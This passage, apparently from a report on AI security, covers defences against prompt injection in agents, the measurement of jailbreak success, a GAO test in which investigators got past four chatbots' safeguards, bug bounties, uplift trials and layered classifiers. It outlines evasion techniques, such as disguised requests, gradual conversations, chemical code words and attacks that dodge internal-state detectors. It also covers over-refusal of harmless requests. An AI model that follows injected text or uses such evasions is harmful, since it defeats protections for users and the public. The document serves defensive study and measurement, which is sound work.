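A third approach is to limit what can happen when the model obeys the wrong text, as it sometimes will. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model had to choose its tools before reading anything from outside. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would pick the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the task requires the tools the attacker wants, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent has to read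 something to find out what to do next.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included two of AgentDojo's developers, goes further by splitting the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the steps, which apply as follows if the user asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's email, extracts the address, fetches the notes and sends them.
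2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check the labels. If the notes are for colleagues only and the address belongs to an outsider, the program refuses to send them.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. But the instruction could make the second model return the attacker's address, which is why the labels are necessary.

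In Ma's tests, no attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without the defence. CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models tested. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction from CaMeL as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so its result is probably near the worst case, but even a stronger model can't plan a task whose steps are in a document it isn't allowed to read.

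Looser designs give up some protection to keep the agent useful. Progent, which restricts the agent to actions that follow from the user's request, let 7.7% of rewritten attacks through on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, which checks whether sensitive details such as a recipient's address come from the user, also kept the success rate of attacks low. Both reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. But Ma and several of the same colleagues developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

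Other defenses put the check outside the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a check in the core of the operating system, where injected text can't change the decision about what the agent may do.

### Limiting the system or training the model

David C thinks developers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and rely on fixed limits that don't depend on its judgement. For example, a model reading a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger would. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance.

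The case for training is that attack rates keep falling while agents stay useful. OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, but compares it to online scams, which societies manage without eliminating. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browser agents.

It seems premature to claim that models are immune to hidden instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a single working attack is enough to disprove a claim of immunity. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Anthropic's browser extension.

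The comparison with scams also supports fixed limits. Companies train their staff to recognise phishing, and some employees click anyway, so a careful company doesn't let one employee move large sums alone. For payments and confidential files, where one mistake can do serious, irreversible harm, the evidence favours fixed limits even if they make the agent less useful. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it specific instructions. Its agents also ask for confirmation before buying something or sending an email, though a user who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

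Limits on a model's actions don't protect the shopper with the kettle, because a slanted summary involves no forbidden action. Debenedetti and colleagues gave a similar example, a hotel listing that contains an instruction to recommend the hotel. CaMeL's second model would still read that listing and could return a biased answer. The user's protection against this kind of attack depends on how well developers have trained the model to ignore instructions in the page.

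## Measuring attacks and safeguards

A jailbreak's success rate depends on the model, but also on which requests the testers choose, how they score the answers, how many tries they allow and how hard they work. Two teams can therefore test the same attack on the same model and get very different success rates without either making a mistake.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Suppose an attack gets answers to 90% of requests for insults and 10% of requests for dangerous technical details. On a test set of 80 requests for insults and 20 for technical details, it succeeds 74% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it succeeds 26% of the time. Shared test sets make studies easier to compare, but developers may train their models on a public set. Xu and colleagues used requests from HarmBench, a benchmark released in early 2024, to compare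 models. They ran two extra checks and concluded that exposure to HarmBench alone didn't explain why some newer models resisted attacks better.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This method can count useless answers as successes. For example, a model asked for a letter impersonating a bank might reply "Certainly, here is a very persuasive letter", then write only three sentences on why good letters matter. The keyword search would count this as a success, even though the answer contains no letter.

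Many researchers now have a language model judge the answers. HarmBench offers two judges, one fine-tuned for the job and one that is a general-purpose model with written instructions. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, uses a graded rubric to deal with empty answers like the one about the bank letter. In outline, its score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings for how specific and convincing the answer is run from 0 to 1. If a judge gave the bank letter 0.1 for being specific and 0.3 for being convincing, its score would be 0.2.

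These methods can disagree widely. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 11 kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o mini and kept 330 answers that contained no refusal phrase. People labelled an answer a success only if it answered the original harmful question completely and clearly. The table compares their labels with the verdicts of several automatic methods, using counts calculated from the published error rates.

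| Scoring method | Answers counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 330 | 100% |
| JailbreakRadar, a 2025 benchmark | 305 | 92% |
| HarmBench, fine-tuned judge | 116 | 35% |
| HarmBench, written instructions | 112 | 34% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% |
| People | 73 | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | About 26 | About 8% |
| Keywords, then Llama Guard | 0 | 0% |

More than three quarters of the answers that weren't refusals were useless to an attacker by this definition. JailbreakRadar's judge accepted most of them because it tended to treat an agreeable tone as success. StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the real successes. Some of these misses may come from the cut-off needed to turn its graded scores into yes-or-no labels that can be compared with people's.

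Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these judges. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, found none of the 73 successes, but the method that used it was still 78% accurate because most of the answers were failures. StrongREJECT was only slightly more accurate, at 81%.

JailMeter was 97% accurate at judging whether jailbreaks succeeded. It splits an answer into pieces, and a language model picks out those that bear on the original question. Two more models check whether the selection answers the question and whether it still contains padding, and these steps repeat until the selection stops improving. The final judge receives only the selected pieces. Without the selection steps, the same judge was 88% accurate, so the padding that jailbreaks add to answers seems to make judges less accurate. But Huang and colleagues designed JailMeter to apply the definition their human labellers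 used. Some of the other judges check for something else, such as whether an answer breaks a company's policy, so a test on another team's labels would be fairer.

They then used a smaller version of JailMeter to rescore the 11 attacks on 12 models. Several attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. These attacks reword the harmful question, sometimes so heavily that the model answers a different question. As in AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often on some small models than on large ones because the small models couldn't follow the attackers' complicated instructions.

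In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard agreed well with people, scoring an F1 of 0.90. Huang and colleagues' result most likely differed because they had removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest answers to score. A judge that does well on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers may still be unable to tell a useful answer from an empty one.

Researchers can avoid relying on judges by using questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, then checked whether the jailbroken models answered correctly. This objectively measures how much a jailbreak damages a model's answers, although mathematics questions may be a poor stand-in for what malicious users want.

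### Repeated tries

Most attackers can try again after a refusal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real tries are not independent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 2% because it always works on 2 requests out of 100 and never on the rest. A hundred tries at each request would still succeed on only 2% of them. If instead half of the requests have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, a hundred tries at each would succeed on about 49% of them. Both cases would average 2% in a test that allows one try per request, as would an equal 2% chance on every request.

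Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the value of repeating a failed attack depends on the attack. They had each attack generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. With an attack that disguises requests as code, all ten prompts apparently ended the same way, in success or failure, on 10 of the 12 questions. The same attack succeeded about 55% of the time on average across ten models. If every try had an even chance of success, all ten would end the same way only about once in 500 times. Someone who has failed ten times with this attack would therefore usually gain little from an eleventh try at the same question. With another attack, the outcome varied on every question, so trying again would help.

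A determined attacker learns from refusals and switches methods, which can make later tries more effective. But a company may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Testers can avoid guessing about these effects by reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

### Thirteen attacks on the same terms

People who develop attacks usually choose their own target models, requests and judges. Xu and colleagues instead ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025 under the same set-up. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks and four of the models.

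| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search using models' word probabilities | 99% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Request inside a harmless-looking task | 86.5% | 79.5% | 27% | 68.5% |
| Gradual conversation | 69.5% | 35.5% | 25% | 53% |
| Variations on ready-made prompts | 88.5% | 1% | 64% | 9% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 61.6% | 23.2% | 23.6% | 16.8% |

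No attack was best against every model. A developer who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet only with variations on ready-made prompts would have thought it almost immune. Averages can mislead too, since an attacker needs only one method that works. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, but the best attack against it succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64% for the best attack against Gemini.

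Xu and colleagues' results don't fully support their description of recent models that reason before answering as a leap in robustness. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than the 59.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Safety seems to depend more on how a developer trains and protects a model than on when it is released. All ten models are now old, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current chatbots.

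The attacks also varied widely in effort. Against a small Llama model, the least demanding attack used about 900 tokens and 15 seconds per request, while the most demanding used 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes. One "attempt" in a table of success rates can therefore include many queries. Reusing prompts made for another model saves that effort, but even the attack that transferred best succeeded only 43% of the time on new models.

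For defences, Xu and colleagues measured the relative reduction in attack success:

reduction = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. They tested five defences on two small open-weight models. Adding a reminder about safety to the prompt reduced success by an average of 91% on the Llama model but only 31% on the Mistral model, so a defence that looks strong on one model may do little for another. A detector that reads the model's internal numbers did best, with reductions of at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks. It did far worse against gradual conversations and requests in other languages, where the reductions were between 20% and 49%. Even with the detector, gradual conversations would still succeed about half the time on the Mistral model.

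### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In a static test, researchers collect attacks first and then run them against a defence. In an adaptive test, they design the attacks around the defence. For a detector that gives each prompt an alarm score D, the attacker's problem changes from finding the most useful answer to

maximise H − λD

where H measures how well the answer serves the harmful request and λ is the weight on avoiding the alarm. An attack that changes its wording after each refusal adapts to some extent, but it may never find the detector's weak points, because it isn't looking for them.

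Defences reported as strong in fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted. The prompt injection detector PIGuard, for example, blocked every fixed attack but not the rewritten ones. Xu and colleagues therefore say that defences based on a model's internal numbers still need testing against attacks designed to evade them. Until then, their detector's reductions of 96% and more measure only how well it stops attackers who don't know it is there.

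An adaptive test also has limits. If a team fails to break a defence in two days, a better team might break it in one, or the same team might break it in a week. Testers can make the result easier to interpret by stating what the attackers knew, how long they had and how much computation they used. A defence that attackers eventually break can still be worthwhile if breaking it takes ten days instead of ten minutes.

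### A government test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators used two of the chatbots, chosen at random, to plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. All four triggered safeguards in response to the investigators' requests, such as refusals, removed text or a suspended account, but the investigators got past them every time with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable.

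*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots, but that the investigators succeeded once they began responding to what each chatbot said. A static test using only the prepared prompts would have given an attack success rate of zero.

Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1% of the answers, but GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker. Both findings can be right, because a few bad answers may be enough for an attacker to succeed, and a plan can also draw on answers that are acceptable individually. The outcome of the whole conversation is the more relevant measure for a safeguard meant to prevent attacks.

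ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO investigators tested each chatbot only once and didn't disclose which one produced which result, so the test can't be used to rank the companies. Even if such attempts succeeded only 47% of the time, all four would succeed in about one in 20 such tests. The result is good evidence that people could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots, but not that they could do so reliably. GAO also couldn't safely check every step of the plans, and a viable plan doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

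The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The GAO report doesn't show whether those improvements would have stopped the investigators, since finding out would require repeating the test. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, quotes GAO's conclusion that misuse is "a growing risk to national and economic security". A single round of tests supports GAO's claim that the risk exists, but can't show that it is growing.

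GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. If that is right, the time saved is the main advantage for an attacker. However, all four tests used a chatbot, so they didn't measure how long the same people would have needed without one.

### Expert testers and bounties

GAO's test is an example of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. Expert red teams can follow up odd behaviour that an automated test would ignore, and a chemist or fraud investigator can tell whether an answer would help someone cause harm. Red teams usually report a list of weaknesses rather than a success rate, because testers pursue whatever looks promising and seldom count their failures.

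Governments now run some of this testing. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Rozen and Godoy report that the American programme, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later expanded to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Testing before release gives a company time to fix what the researchers find.

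Outsiders can learn from these tests only if someone publishes the results. The Decoder reports that the findings of one US government red-teaming exercise were never published, and that an anonymous participant suspected a political motive. There are good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but organizers can leave out the method and still publish how many testers took part, how long they worked and how often they succeeded.

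In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders only if they report a weakness. This attracts more people than the company could employ, with a wider range of skills. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of safety, because skilled people may not have tried, or may be able to earn more by selling what they find. The company can learn more by recording how many people took part and how many hours they spent.

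The overlap between testers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of around 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones. It is also hard to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same weakness.

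### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so every test of a safeguard needs a matching test of false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. The most informative test requests look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Testers can pair each one with a similarly worded harmful request to expose a model that reacts to single words, as Llama 2 seemed to.

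Ordinary tests of ability don't measure how often a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests. Xu and colleagues found that most of the five defences hardly affected a model's performance on subjects such as logic and mathematics. That rules out some kinds of damage, but questions on these subjects rarely resemble requests for help with a crime. A defence that refused every question containing the word "poison" could get the same result and still refuse to help a parent worried about poisoning.

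A stricter safeguard usually stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Suppose one safeguard stops 95% of jailbreaks and refuses 8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while another stops 90% and refuses 1%. They may differ only because the second is set to be more lenient. To find out which is better, testers can adjust both until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many attacks each stops.

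The right setting depends on what the safeguard protects against. Refusing eight requests in a hundred would be hard to justify for preventing rude jokes. It might be acceptable for a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses, where few people have a reason to ask and one answer that should have been refused could do far more harm.

### Comparing people with and without a model

An attack success rate shows how often a model gives an answer, and a good judge can tell whether the answer is complete, but neither measures uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which records of misuse lack, so researchers run controlled trials, randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without the model. Graders then score the results without knowing which group produced them. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more motivated than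 those who don't.

Small trials can't settle much. Suppose 8 of 20 people with the model complete the task, compared with 5 of 20 without it. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.146

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −14 to +44 points, so the model might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances of success. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. A small trial that found "no significant uplift" may therefore have been too small to detect a real uplift.

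Researchers also have to decide what the trial should measure. They can test a model with its safeguards switched off to measure what an attacker could gain by getting past them, or test the public version to measure what an attacker gains in practice, given the time lost to refusals. The choice of comparison group matters as much. If the group can use only a search engine, the trial measures the uplift from AI in general. A company deciding whether to release a model learns more if the group can also use an open-weight model, because the trial then measures what the company's model adds to what anyone can download.

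Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack. They can have volunteers write a plan for experts to grade, but a convincing plan may still fail in practice. They can instead set a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as a laboratory procedure with a safe organism. This tests whether people can follow the model's advice in hands-on work, though success at the safe task may not mean they could do the dangerous one.

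The volunteers in an uplift trial may not resemble real attackers. Students paid for an afternoon have less time and less reason to persist than someone who has planned a crime for months, so a short trial could underestimate uplift. A trial could also overestimate uplift if the organisers supply equipment or clear steps that a real attacker would have to obtain or work out alone. Large trials with realistic tasks take months, and by the time the results are ready, people may be using a more capable model than the one tested.

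## Protecting deployed models against misuse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can try to stop harmful requests when the user opens an account, when the message arrives, while the model answers, and afterwards. Each check uses different information, so a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next.

### A request's path through the checks

When someone opens an account, the company that runs a language model can check their phone number, payment card and country, and turn away people it has already banned. But it can't know whether a new customer will ask for, say, a program that collects saved passwords from other people's computers. Attackers can also avoid these checks by stealing access. Anthropic reports that attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

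An input filter checks each message before it reaches the model. It would probably catch an open request for a password stealer, but it might miss the same request disguised in a way that the model can decode and a small classifier can't. It also can't examine the model's answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet.

The model then either helps or refuses. It usually interprets a message better than a filter does, and it considers the whole conversation. But most jailbreaks target this decision, and once a model starts helping, it rarely stops.

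An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Because it examines the answer rather than the request, it can recognize a complete password stealer however the attacker worded the request. It is less reliable when the answer is written in code words or contains only a piece of the program that is harmless by itself, such as a function that opens a file.

The company can later review the account and see how the thief's requests fit together, but by then the model has already answered them, and the review covers only what the thief did through that account. It can still show how a user has combined ordinary techniques into a complete attack, which Guru and colleagues consider the mark of the most dangerous hackers.

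### Training a model to reason about rules

In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of refusals. OpenAI introduced a different method, deliberative alignment, with its o1 reasoning models in late 2024. A model first receives a request and the relevant written rules, and reasons about how the rules apply before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the best results. The developers then fine-tune the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. Further training rewards answers that follow the rules.

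Having a model reason about safety rules before it answers could help with disguised requests, because a model that decodes a request in its reasoning can apply the rules even if the disguise is new. It could also reduce false refusals, since the rules state what is allowed. OpenAI reported improvements in both. The method needs no separate filter, but the extra reasoning costs the company money and makes users wait. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself, as Ri and colleagues found that reasoning seldom changed whether a model refused. Xu's tests of o1-mini also showed that jailbreaks still work on reasoning models.

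*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured what safety training achieves by itself, with no filters and with reasoning switched off. The test allowed 36 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 8 of the requests when asked plainly, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave one to 6. The most effective attack that hides a request inside another task raised those numbers to 98 and 60. Both models are old now, but the increase shows why companies add filters.

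### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's filters also start from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution" that lists what a user may and may not ask for. For example, users may ask about school chemistry but not about how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. Programs then translated and rephrased these and added known jailbreaks. The results became training data for an input classifier and an output classifier. The developers can cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating new data.

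The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

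Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to break the system, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found one that worked on all ten test questions. One apparent success came from a programming error, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. However, the testers attacked an earlier, stricter prototype that refused far more harmless requests, so their results and the 0.38-point figure come from different systems. Anthropic says that a bug bounty did produce one universal jailbreak.

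Further testing revealed a weakness in filters that read requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless to a filter that hadn't read the request. The new system therefore uses a classifier that reads both. A probe, a detector that needs much less computing power than the classifier, checks all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total.

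The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
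| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the first system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the last adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1%.

Anthropic reports that false refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic.

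The last row alone is also weak evidence of greater protection. At the first system's rate, testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, because testers found 8 weaknesses in them and the first system's rate predicts about 19. However, the rewards and questions changed between tests, and expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system using automated tools and a lot of effort.

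Attacks that get past the filters can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

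A probe uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. In its simplest form, it calculates

chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of internal numbers at the current token, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

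One odd word can produce a high probe score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from their testers, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. That probe was nearly as good as a small separate classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Those recorded attacks were not designed to fool the probe. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who can see both the model and the detector. One older detector checks whether the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusal. When the attack searched for prompts that avoided this direction, the detector caught almost none of them. The share of attacks that both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection was 78% on Llama 2 and 90%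 on Vicuna, another small model.

One detector follows a prompt through the model's layers and checks which known harmless prompts it most resembles at each layer. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones. On Llama 2, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% even when the attacker knew how it worked. Such an attack would be much harder on a company's private model, because outsiders can't see inside it. But a detector that flags 5% of ordinary prompts can't block requests by itself on a busy service, and could only select them for a closer check.

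A developer can also use a model's internal signals to change its computation. Kadali and Papalexakis had a small Llama model skip the layers that responded most strongly to jailbreaks. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. They used an existing version of the model that no longer refused requests, so the result measures only the effect of skipping layers. Disrupting the model's behaviour on 6% of harmless prompts would be too much for most services.

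### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

A second check on the flagged requests can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false alarms remain, so 64% are correct. However, 10 harmful requests now get through instead of 5.

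This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, so that the second clears 99% of harmless requests even among those the first one flagged. That is optimistic, because a toxicologist's question about a nerve agent, for example, may well set off both. If the second check also flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,090 alarms would remain, and only 90 of them would be correct.

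Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two classifiers did. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Checks that work in different ways therefore seem to be more independent of each other, although the result doesn't show that they are fully independent.

A company can also block a request when either check flags it, instead of requiring both. In the example, running both checks on every request would catch nearly all 100 harmful requests but wrongly block about 15,000 harmless ones. That might be acceptable for a few narrow subjects, but not for a whole service.

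### Combining defences at different stages

CASCADE, a study by Luo and Han, tested 15 defences and many combinations of them. The defences act at three stages: input filters screen the prompt, other methods alter the prompt to make the model more careful, and output filters screen the answer. Within each group of filters, any single filter could block a request. The table gives the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend for different needs. To measure answer quality, a judge model compared the protected model's answers with a reference model's. The score is how often the judge preferred the protected model's answers, relative to the same rate for the model without defences.

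| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, altered prompt, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two input filters, two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two smaller input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Altering the prompt was by far the weakest kind of defence, cutting attack success by at most 30.5% on its own. Adding more filters at the same stage soon stopped helping much. Two output filters cut attack success by 83.7%, and four by 87.6%.

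The results also indicate whether the input and output filters fail independently. On their own, the two input filters in the second combination reduced attack success to 17.7% of its original level, and the two output filters reduced it to 16.3%. If the two stages failed independently, using both would leave about 2.9% (0.177 × 0.163). The measured figure was 5.4%, almost twice as much. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over five attacks with repeated tries, but it suggests that attacks that get past one stage are more likely than others to get past the next.

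On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the strongest combination cut attack success by 100% and 96.3%. It also refused about 8% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, though neither model refused any of them without it. The two smaller input filters refused only 1.2% of these questions and cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%. A company would have to decide whether the extra protection is worth several times as many false refusals.

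Luo and Han tested only single-message attacks, chosen for how well they worked on unprotected models. An attacker who knew the combination, or spread the request over a conversation, might do better.

### Closing accounts and sharing intelligence

Closing an account stops a user only until they open or steal another, so the investigation behind a ban can be more useful than the ban. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic used their findings to train its classifiers and probes to recognise techniques common among high-risk hackers. The company is also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own. Its most capable models now block some activity, such as ransomware development, as it happens.

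Anthropic also shares what it learns with governments and other companies, including technical details that can help them recognise the same group. This matters because an attacker who loses one account can move to another company's model. But the technical details can go out of date quickly. The Russian spying operation kept rebuilding its malware, so a description of last week's file may not match this week's. Information about how a group works, or who is in it, should stay useful for longer.

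### Limiting who can use a model

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released four versions, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, which gave researchers time to study the risks at each step. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest version. But anyone could then download that version, and OpenAI had no way to take it back. The delay also depended on nobody else building the same model, and two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version in August.

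Anthropic now restricts access by user and purpose. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models released in November share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer rather than none.

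The two approaches differ most in what the company can do after release. Anthropic runs the model itself, so it can tighten a filter or withdraw access, as it has already had to do. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that the company released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after limiting a model of this level to a handful of organisations. A jailbreak then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned by July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

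OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 protected the model completely until the company released it or someone copied it. Anthropic's split, which gives approved organisations a less restricted model, can last as long as the company keeps the model on its own computers. But it depends on filters that sometimes fail and on checks on who applies for access, and someone who steals an approved organisation's access can use the less restricted model.

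### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic made Fable 5's first safeguards cautious. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but they affected biologists far more than most users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the system at first diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work. Anthropic defended the caution by saying its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a bioweapon.

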